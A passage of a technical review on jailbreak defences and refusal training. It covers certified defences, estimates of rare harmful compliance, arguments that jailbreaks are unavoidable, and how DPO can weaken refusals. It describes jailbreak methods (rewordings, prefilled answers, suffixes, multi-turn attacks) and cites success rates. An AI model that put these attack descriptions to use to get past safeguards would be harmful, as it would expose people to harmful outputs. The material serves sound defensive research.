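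Attack tests can't easily fill this gap, because randomness can also keep them from finding attacks that exist. Chen and colleagues ran a strong attack with full access to each defended system. Defences without randomness refused 0% to 2% of the prompts, while SmoothLLM refused 62% to 68%. Chen and colleagues consider SmoothLLM's figures too optimistic for this reason.

### Rewordings

A radius of two or six replacements doesn't cover most rewordings or translations. Even a one-word insertion can fall outside it, because adding a word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token, which counts as replacing nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues say that their certificates don't handle insertions or deletions, and that handling them may require random alterations that change the length of the text. Erase-and-check handles insertions but not rewordings.

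Any protection against rewordings therefore depends on how the defended system happens to behave. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) designed a successor to *SmoothLLM* to provide this protection, described in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. They replace random character changes with alterations that preserve the prompt's meaning, such as paraphrases, and train a small network to choose among them. Lin and colleagues compared the methods under an attack that rewrites requests in fluent language, and measured how often each system followed ordinary instructions correctly.

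| Defence | Attack success, Vicuna | Attack success, GPT-3.5 | Instructions followed, Vicuna | Instructions followed, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 56% | 38.1% | 63.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% | 8% | 19.3% | 47.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 34% | 19.8% | 44.0% |
| Semantic smoothing | 22% | 24% | 35.4% | 58.7% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 20% | 12% | 36.7% | 61.2% |

Erase-and-check blocked the most attacks, although its certificate doesn't apply to them. It also halved Vicuna's score on ordinary instructions. Semantic smoothing and Disrupt-and-Rectify kept most of the model's usefulness but let more attacks through. A stronger rewording attack still succeeded against Disrupt-and-Rectify 38% of the time on Vicuna and 31% on GPT-3.5. Both models are far weaker than current assistants, so the comparison between defences is more informative than the absolute rates.

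### Harmless requests certified as refusals

A certificate can also apply to a mistaken refusal. In the example with 10 of 100 tokens, a model that refuses every fragment gets the maximum radius of six on every prompt, including harmless ones.

Added text can also turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions followed by "Do not answer this". Erase-and-check must flag the combination if the filter flags the request alone. Ordinary questions can be flagged for the same reason. If the filter flags "How do I kill my neighbour", erase-and-check must also flag "How do I kill my neighbour's weeds?", because erasing the last few tokens leaves the shorter text.

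Kumar and colleagues certify only harmful prompts, arguing that an attacker has little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful. This addresses attacks on harmless prompts, but not false alarms in everyday use. Kumar and colleagues tested for those with 520 harmless prompts written by ChatGPT, and 97% or more passed. Lin and colleagues' results on ordinary instructions suggest a much higher rate of false alarms, although an instruction can also fail for other reasons.

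Chen and colleagues estimated the largest radius that could be correct for token replacements. In each of the 50 AdvBench prompts, they marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would eliminate the harmful meaning. If two tokens are enough, a detector that is always right can have a radius of at most one, because replacing those two tokens can make the prompt harmless. The average limit was 2.12 tokens, close to the 2.02 they certified for GPT-4o. A much larger radius on these short prompts would therefore require the detector to flag harmless requests.

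One of their configurations exceeded the limit, with an average radius of 2.76 for the Llama-3-8B detector when GPT-4o restored the masked text. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after the key words have changed. They conclude that future certificates may need to measure distance in meaning rather than in tokens. They also show that heavy random alteration can give an infinite radius for attacks at the end of a prompt, but warn against reading this as a success, since a few added words may change the right answer.

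### Computing cost

The running time depends on the kind of guarantee. With DistilBERT as the filter, erase-and-check took at most 0.3 seconds per harmless prompt to cover a block of up to 30 inserted tokens. For scattered tokens, it took 0.32 seconds to cover two, 4.59 seconds to cover four and 28.11 seconds to cover six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters tokens, and included the case to show that the method could handle such an attack.

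Voting multiplies the number of model runs. Lin and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds for a single query, 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten. They point out that two copies stopped nearly all fragile attacks, but this is a measured result against a known attack, not a guarantee. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per prompt, and their full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight GPUs. Using 10,000 copies would have lowered the average radius from about 1.6 to 1.4 tokens. Applying their threshold to a new prompt also takes tens of thousands of copies, because the system can't reliably detect a share of 1 in 22,000 with fewer.

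Kumar and colleagues also offer versions that need less computation, for cases where a certificate isn't necessary. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, and it caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. It provides no certificate because it may skip the one shortened prompt that would reveal the original request.

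## How often will rare compliance appear over many attempts?

Even a model with a wide refusal–compliance gap will sometimes comply if its replies are sampled. If only two first tokens were possible, one refusing and one complying, a gap of Δ would give compliance odds of e^(−Δ). Li and Liu measured a median gap of 12.7 in an aligned Llama model, which would give odds of about 1 in 330,000. A sampling temperature of 2 would halve the gap and raise the odds to about 1 in 570, but it wouldn't change the greedy reply.

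If a model complies with probability p on each of N independent attempts, the chance that it complies at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 in 330,000, that chance is about 3% over 10,000 attempts and 95% over a million.

Most of the risk comes from the prompts with the smallest gaps. Suppose 999 prompts have a gap of 12.7 and one has a gap of 1.5. That one prompt has an 18% chance of compliance, while the other 999 together add only 0.003 expected cases, so it accounts for about 98% of the expected compliance. The average gap is 12.69, and using it to calculate expected compliance would give an underestimate by a factor of 60. To predict how often a model complies, we need the lower tail of its gaps rather than the average or the median.

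### What repeated sampling finds

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured rare compliance directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1, and another model judged the answers.

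| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.2-1B, the model with the median gap of 12.7, the two-token calculation gives a typical prompt a 3% chance of a compliant opening in 10,000 samples, far below the 99.5% in the table. Li and Liu used different prompts, and the calculation also leaves out replies that open with some other word or turn harmful later.

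Judging errors could also inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer as harmful for 63% of requests, even if the model never complied. The result for Olmo suggests a lower error rate, at least on that model's answers.

Sampling this much takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If these probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.1, a harmful answer counts as 0.001 of a harmful answer. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that ordinary rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude,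 so an estimate for one wording poorly predicts how often harmful answers will appear in real use.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) presents a newer method that samples only from the original model and shifts effort towards partial replies that look likely to lead to the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "still in its infancy".

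### Forecasting from a small test

Developers can test only a small fraction of the prompts that a model will receive after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest prompts will be in a much larger set. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

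Their method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. They then fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. If Q(n) is the probability that only 1 in n queries exceeds, the line implies

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

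where the fit determines C and k. Suppose Q is 10⁻⁸ for 1 query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for 1 in 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 1 query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with no harmful answers could therefore still point to serious risk at larger scale.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared the results with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of using only the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by a factor of 10.

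| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10, so some of the rest must have been very far off. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

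Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates, which use a judge instead of a fixed sentence or keyword, accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on new queries.

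The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which would break this assumption. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the method to agents and trains them so that a small test better forecasts their worst cases. It also warns that importance sampling, by design, causes many failures during testing, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

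### Estimating the tail of a gap

Another approach is to estimate how often a gap changes sign over random prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for this kind of problem on small transformers with one, two or four layers. The goal was to estimate the probability that a random input gives a chosen token the highest logit. The true probabilities, found by running about 4.3 billion inputs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

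The simplest method fits a bell curve to the difference between the chosen token's logit and the highest logit, then calculates how much of the curve lies above zero. It did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Estimates this far into the tail are very sensitive to the shape of the curve. If refusal gaps averaged 12.7 with a standard deviation of 3, a bell curve would put about 1 in 87,000 below zero. With a standard deviation of 4, it would put about 1 in 1,300 there.

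A better method splits the model's final hidden states into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the chosen token, did even better. Unlike the recombination method, though, it needs to find such an input and can fail completely if it doesn't.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same test and found that the input searches often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had corrected such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into more common steps, so a one-in-a-million event could become six one-in-ten steps. When overestimates and underestimates counted about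 equally, this method was the most accurate on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the recombination method scored best because it tends to overestimate.

All these results are for single tokens in very small models under greedy decoding. A harmful answer is many tokens long, and checking an estimate against billions of runs is harder for a large model.

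### Can training remove the last of the risk?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if training makes a behaviour rare but not impossible, some prompt can bring it back. They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (bad) to +1 (good) and make three assumptions:

- The model's distribution over texts is a mixture, αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, in which the badly behaved part P₋ has a weight α above zero.
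- P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence has a log-probability that is higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β on average.
- After any prompt at all, the average score of P₋ is at most γ, which is below zero.

The prompt then acts as evidence about which part of the mixture the text comes from. For any small ε, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

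(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

With log(1/α) = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the required prompt is about five sentences long. Making the bad behaviour a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences. Generating 100 replies and choosing the best-behaved adds less than one. If a wider gap corresponds to a smaller α, the required prompt grows only slowly as the gap widens.

The third assumption is the most demanding. Softmax gives every possible text some probability, including harmful text, but this doesn't imply that part of the model stays harmful after every prompt. A model could occasionally begin a harmful answer and still return to refusing, whatever came before, and the theorem wouldn't apply to such a model.

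Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract P₋ from a real model, so they substituted a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to behave badly. A few sentences changed the original model's behaviour, roughly as the theory predicts. They tested agreeableness and anti-immigration views, not dangerous instructions. They also estimated that β was five times as large in a model trained with RLHF as in the pretrained model. They conjecture that RLHF may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring back with a prompt.

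Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous procedure, and a query, the wording that asks about it. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that harmful answers remain possible after safety training. They also assume that an attacker who changes only the query can shift the model's distribution over answers towards harm by a distance of up to ε. A jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a small threshold.

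For a model drawn at random from those that training might produce, the attacker succeeds with probability at least

1 − γₛ · (1 − Φ(a))

Here a grows with ε and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. The factor γₛ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with an even spread over all possible distributions. If Φ(a) = 0.99 and γₛ = 1, the attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time. If γₛ is 100 or more, the bound is zero or negative, so it doesn't guarantee the attacker any success. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that training concentrates models strongly enough to prevent jailbreaks, although Su and colleagues call it "Jailbreak is unavoidable".

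Su and colleagues also propose a change to preference training. RLHF penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, which is a weakness because the reference model still gives harmful answers some probability. For harmful prompts only, they add an instruction to the reference model's prompt telling it to follow ethical standards. The model in training still receives the original prompt, but the penalty now pulls it towards safer answers.

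With this change to DPO, average attack success fell modestly, from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 AdvBench prompts. The score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. Adding the instruction to every prompt, including harmless ones, made the model less safe.

### Missing knowledge and external filters

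Both arguments assume that the model can produce the harmful answer. Su and colleagues' assumption that harmful answers remain possible fails if developers remove dangerous information from the training data and the model can't work it out. Wolf and colleagues' mixture then has no part that reliably gives correct instructions, although it may have one that gives incorrect ones. A user or a search tool could still supply the missing information in the prompt.

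An external filter doesn't change the model, but it changes what users receive. If the filter blocks every harmful answer, the system has zero probability of returning one, and neither argument applies to it. Real filters make mistakes, so the arguments can still apply to the harmful answers that get through. If a model complies once in 10,000 attempts and the filter independently misses 1% of harmful answers, a harmful answer gets through once in a million attempts. An attacker who looks for answers that the filter misses would succeed more often.

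### Bounding the average risk

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, combine a filter with a statistical bound. A guard model checks each claim as the language model generates it, and the system regenerates any claim the guard flags. They prove that the resulting answers follow the model's original distribution, restricted to answers the guard accepts. The proof covers the method without the extra resampling step they use when generation gets stuck, and it assumes that an answer containing a flagged part is always unsafe as a whole.

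To bound the risk, they run the system on N calibration prompts and average the guard's risk scores, which range from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). They calculate an upper limit on the true average with each of two standard inequalities and use the lower one. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of calibration prompts. If all 1,000 calibration answers score zero and δ is 0.05, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. A limit of 1 in 330,000 would take about a million prompts, all scoring zero.

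Kang and colleagues state their theorem as a bound on the risk for a given prompt, but their proof bounds only the average risk over prompts. Unlike a certified radius, the bound therefore gives no guarantee for any particular prompt, so, like a margin bound, it is weak against an attacker who chooses prompts. It also holds only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

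In tests on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the measured risk stayed below the 10% target in every configuration. The prompts included attacks, but Kang and colleagues had optimized these against the language model without the guard. The guard also scores the answers it has filtered, so a harmful answer that it mistakes for a safe one lowers the measured risk.

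## Does preference training widen the gap?

Li and Liu found a wider median gap after alignment in all three models they compared, but alignment there meant supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF, so the result doesn't show how much preference training contributed. The mathematics of preference training predicts how much it should widen the gap on its own. In practice, preference training often widens the gap less than predicted, and in some experiments it has made models refuse less.

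### The gap at the optimum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the goal of RLHF as maximizing

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers y drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

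For each prompt x, the model that maximizes this expression is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To get the odds of refusing over complying, we divide the formula for a refusal by the formula for a compliant answer. Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (reward for refusing − reward for complying) / β

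Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at −3.8, the median gap in Li and Liu's Qwen model before alignment, and refusing earns 0.5 more reward than complying. With β = 0.1, the log-odds after training are −3.8 + 0.5/0.1 = +1.2, which makes refusal about 3 times as likely as compliance. With β = 0.5, the same reward difference raises the log-odds by only 1, to −2.8, so compliance is still more likely.

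The formula applies to whole answers, while the refusal–compliance gap compares first tokens. If all refusals receive one reward and all compliant answers another, the formula also holds for the total probability of each kind of answer. The first-token gap then changes by the amount the formula gives, if the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies.

If refusing earns 0.5 more reward on every harmful prompt, every gap rises by 5 points at β = 0.1. A prompt whose gap starts at −10 ends at −5, where compliance is still about 150 times as likely as refusal. The lower tail of the gaps, which determines how often the model complies when compliance is rare, moves up by the same amount but doesn't get narrower.

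*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the rewards in the formula with human preferences. It uses the standard Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of people preferring one answer to another equal the difference in reward. If 60% of raters prefer the refusal, the difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, this adds about 4 points to the gap, just enough to make refusal the more likely answer in the Qwen example. If 90% prefer the refusal, the gap grows by about 22 points.

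If every rater prefers the refusal, the target gap in DPO between the refusal and the compliant answer is infinite. Most preference data sets record only one rater's choice or the majority verdict, so 60% agreement looks the same as 100%. Rho (2025) points out in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that when the data show only unanimous preferences, DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart without limit. If the refusal always wins in a safety data set, the gap a model reaches therefore depends on how long and how fast developers train it.

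### The DPO loss and saturation

DPO uses the same formula in reverse, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. Solving it for the reward expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. The reward margin of a pair is then

m = β · log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Training starts from the reference model, so m starts at 0 and the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69.

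Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer and pushes down the rejected one's. Both pushes have strength β · σ(−m), where m is the reward margin. The weight σ(−m) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as m grows, so training concentrates on pairs the model hasn't yet learned. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weight.

Training also saturates, because the weight shrinks as the reward margin grows. Suppose the preferred answer has gained 10 nats relative to the rejected one, where a gain of 1 nat makes an answer e (about 2.7) times as likely. At β = 0.5, the reward margin is 5 and the weight is 0.0067, about one seventy-fifth of its starting value. At β = 0.1, the margin is only 1 and the weight is still 0.27.

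The weight depends on how much the refusal has gained on the compliant answer relative to the reference model, not on whether the refusal is now more likely. If the reference model favoured compliance by 20 nats and the refusal has gained 10, the compliant answer is still about 22,000 times as likely as the refusal. Yet at β = 0.5, this pair would have almost no further influence on training.

Chen and colleagues calculated how far the loss must fall before the preferred answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability c nats higher, the loss must fall to −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, this is 0.52 for c = 3.8, 0.13 for c = 20 and 0.000045 for c = 100. Differences of tens of nats are plausible for whole answers, because an answer's log-probability is the sum over all its tokens.

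They then used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preference pairs that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The reward margin grew mostly on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. If the same holds for refusals, DPO would mainly strengthen refusals that the model already preferred.

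But these pairs included more than refusals, and ranking two fixed texts differs from generating an answer. A short answer tends to have a higher probability than a long one, whatever its content. Late in training, the share of correctly ranked pairs kept rising while a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers less often. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

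### When both answers become less likely

The reward margin can grow even while refusals become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a refusal from −20 to −30 and that of a harmful answer from −20 to −60. The refusal loses 10 nats and the harmful answer loses 40, so the margin at β = 0.1 rises from 0 to 3, even though the refusal has become about 22,000 times less likely.

A single refusal text usually has a tiny probability, so lowering that probability hardly matters if other refusals gain what it loses. But if similar refusals become less likely at the same time, the effect is large, because probabilities must sum to 1 and other answers gain what the refusals lose.

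The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) consider a reference model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The preferred answer's log-probability can rise by at most 0.92 nats, but the rejected answer's can fall without limit. If training cuts the preferred answer's probability to 0.2 and the rejected answer's to 0.0001, the preferred answer gains 6.2 nats relative to the rejected one, so the loss falls. Meanwhile, the combined probability of all other answers rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

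In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that DPO on general chat data lowered the average log-probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers in held-out pairs. The two answers in a pair are often similar, so a change that makes one less likely tends to do the same to the other. For 71.4% of held-out pairs, the gradients of the two log-probabilities pointed in broadly the same direction.

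In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning. In one of their single-prompt experiments, they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at one stage, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most.

Training a model to prefer one refusal over another can make it more likely to comply, as a simplified example shows. A token's logit is the product of the model's final hidden state and a vector that belongs to the token. Suppose each vector is a single number: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference, (−1) − (−2) = +1. A step of 1 changes the logit of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. This makes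 "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals. They took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and had each model answer every request in their data set twice. They marked refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to pick the better answer when both were refusals or both were compliant. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals.

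DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. Before training, Llama twice refused to write an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training, it wrote the email. The training wasn't meant to make the models more helpful, so a deliberate trade of safety for helpfulness can't explain the drop.

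The table compares this run with three variations. The middle columns give the average change in the log-probability of the preferred answers, in nats.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the model's own answers | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| The same, plus supervised training on preferred answers | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO on pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |
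| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers | −45.7 | −27.7 | increase |

To find the least similar pairs, the team summed the model's hidden states over each answer to get a vector s⁺ for the preferred answer and s⁻ for the rejected one. They scored similarity as s⁺·s⁻ − ‖s⁺‖², and adjusted the score for answer length when filtering. In separate tests on general chat data, training on groups of pairs with higher scores consistently lowered the probability of the preferred answers more.

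Even the preferred answer's probability can be a misleading guide to whether a model will refuse. In the last row of the table, it fell substantially in both models, yet they refused more often, so the lost probability must have gone mostly to other refusals. The third row suggests that DPO is safer when each pair contrasts a refusal with a compliant answer, although that run also used a learning rate five times lower.

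Other remedies change the loss. Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected answer's reward by a factor between 0 and 1, which raises the probability of preferred answers but usually reduces the reward margin. Cho and colleagues replace the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture, λπ + (1 − λ)π₀, where π is its current probability and π₀ its starting one. This limits how much the loss can fall by making the rejected answer rarer. For a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the preferred answer's probability can't drop below (1 − λ) times its starting value, or half that value when λ = 0.5. The bound applies to the preferred answer in the training pair, but not to all other refusals.

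### A reward margin without refusals

A model can also learn to favour the refusals in its training pairs and still never refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests.

The most informative attempt used the first generation of the model, which has about 1.7 billion parameters. The team paired refusals with harmful answers the model had generated itself, and set β to 0.1. After 153 training steps, the reward margin was 1.03 and was positive on nearly every training pair. Yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and its replies to four of the training prompts didn't change either.

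A reward margin has no maximum, although Menezes and colleagues call this one perfect. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1.03 is a relative gain of only about 10 nats over the whole answer. The refusals had gained 8.5 nats and the harmful answers had lost about 1.8, so likelihood displacement wasn't the cause. Spread evenly over a 30-token refusal, 8.5 nats would make each token about 1.3 times as likely. With that gain, a first refusing token that began several points behind would still be behind after training. A positive margin on nearly every pair also doesn't show that the refusals had become more likely than the harmful answers.

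The weight at a margin of 1.03 is 0.26, more than half its starting value, so saturation doesn't explain the result, and longer training might have produced refusals. Menezes and colleagues blame the model's strong tendency to comply and the small data set. They also point out that the training metric scores two fixed texts, with the model given the correct earlier tokens at each step. In use, the model has to generate the first refusing token itself.

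This result comes from one small model tested on 16 requests, so its true refusal rate could be as high as 17% (a 95% upper limit). Training the second generation of the model on about 28,400 preference pairs from other developers also failed to make it safer, but the paper gives few details.

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals worked much better than DPO. The second-generation model refused 1% to 3% of harmful requests before this training and 97.2% of 218 held-out requests after it. The comparison isn't controlled, since the best-documented DPO run used the older model and different data. But the choice of loss could also matter, because the supervised loss falls only when the refusal itself becomes more likely, whereas the DPO loss can fall because the refusal has become more likely relative to one particular harmful answer.

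### Training refusal and harm separately

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, give the fullest comparison of DPO with alternatives on refusal under attack. They argue that DPO gives refusals too little direct reinforcement. Their analysis treats each answer as a single token. Once the refusal's logit has risen by C more than the harmful answer's, the weight DPO puts on raising it further is at most about e^(−βC). With β = 0.5 and C = 10, this bound is 0.0067, the same value as in the earlier example.

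Their method, DOOR, splits the loss into two parts:

−log π(refusal | x, start of a harmful answer) − (2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π(harmful | x) / π₀(harmful | x)))

The first part is supervised training on refusals. The model receives a harmful request and the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and learns to refuse from that point. The second part, called negative preference optimization, makes harmful answers less likely than they were under the reference model. Its updates shrink as those answers become less likely.

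In DOOR, the weight on raising the refusal's logit is always 1, but the gradient also lowers all logits a little, which cancels part of the increase. When the harmful answer has become much rarer than in the reference model, the net weight is about 1 − p, where p is the refusal's probability. Suppose the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful answer have risen by 10 nats, but p is only 0.1 because other answers hold most of the rest. DOOR's net weight is then about 0.9, whereas DPO's weight at β = 0.5 is 0.0067.

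A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens that matter for refusing, such as "cannot". Each token's weight is the ratio of its probability under a model already trained for safety, for instance with DPO, to its probability under the reference model, with that ratio raised to the power 1/τ. With τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, a token that is 32 times as likely under the safety-trained model gets a weight of 2.

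Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3-8B with several kinds of attack. In the main one, the model has to continue a reply that already begins with harmful text. The table gives attack success rates. The supervised training in the second row includes the same kind of partial harmful answers that DOOR uses.

| Training | Prefilled answers | Machine-generated suffixes | Multi-turn dialogue |
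|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| Supervised training on refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |

DPO more than halved the success rate of attacks that prefill the model's answer, so preference training made refusals harder to overturn here. DOOR and W-DOOR reduced it considerably further. But supervised training alone achieved most of the improvement, and the training examples closely resemble the attack. Against machine-generated suffixes, DPO did slightly better than supervised training.

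None of the methods helped much in multi-turn dialogue, where an attacker works towards the harmful request over several messages. In the larger model, W-DOOR lowered attack success by 7.4 percentage points and DPO did not lower it at all. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, W-DOOR lowered it from 55.4% to 34.7%, DPO to 44.6% and DOOR to 52.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the lack of long conversations in the training data may explain the weak results.

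They also treat success with prefilled answers as a reliable sign of overall robustness, because their own methods ranked similarly across attacks. One comparison model, a version of Llama-3-8B whose developers had changed how it represents harmful content internally, doesn't fit this pattern. Prefilled answers succeeded against it 33.8% of the time, more often than against any model in the table except the original, but multi-turn attacks succeeded only 21.3% of the time. Resistance to one kind of attack therefore doesn't establish a general margin.

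The probabilities partly support the argument about DPO. After a harmful opening, the DPO model assigned even lower probability to the tokens of safe answers than the original model did. Attacks still succeeded less often against it, which is possible because DPO also suppresses harmful continuations. So the gap between refusal and compliance can widen even as refusals become rarer, with the lost probability going to replies that neither refuse nor comply.

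The timing of the gains is weaker evidence for saturation. Gemma gained most of its resistance to prefilled answers in the first of ten passes through the data, as expected if DPO's weight fades early, but the supervised methods also levelled off early.

### Adding a target margin

A target margin γ delays saturation by changing the loss to −log σ(m − γ), where m is the reward margin. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* uses this formula for two earlier methods, ODPO and SimPO. ODPO measures the reward margin against the reference model, as DPO does. SimPO uses no reference model and defines an answer's reward as β times its average log-probability per token.

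With γ = 5, a pair with a reward margin of 5 has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.0067. The weight doesn't fall to 0.0067 until the margin reaches 10. For ODPO at β = 0.5, this means the refusal can gain 20 nats on compliance, relative to the reference model, before the weight falls that low, compared with 10 nats under DPO. If the reference model favoured compliance by 30 nats, the trained model would still favour it by 10 nats at that point.

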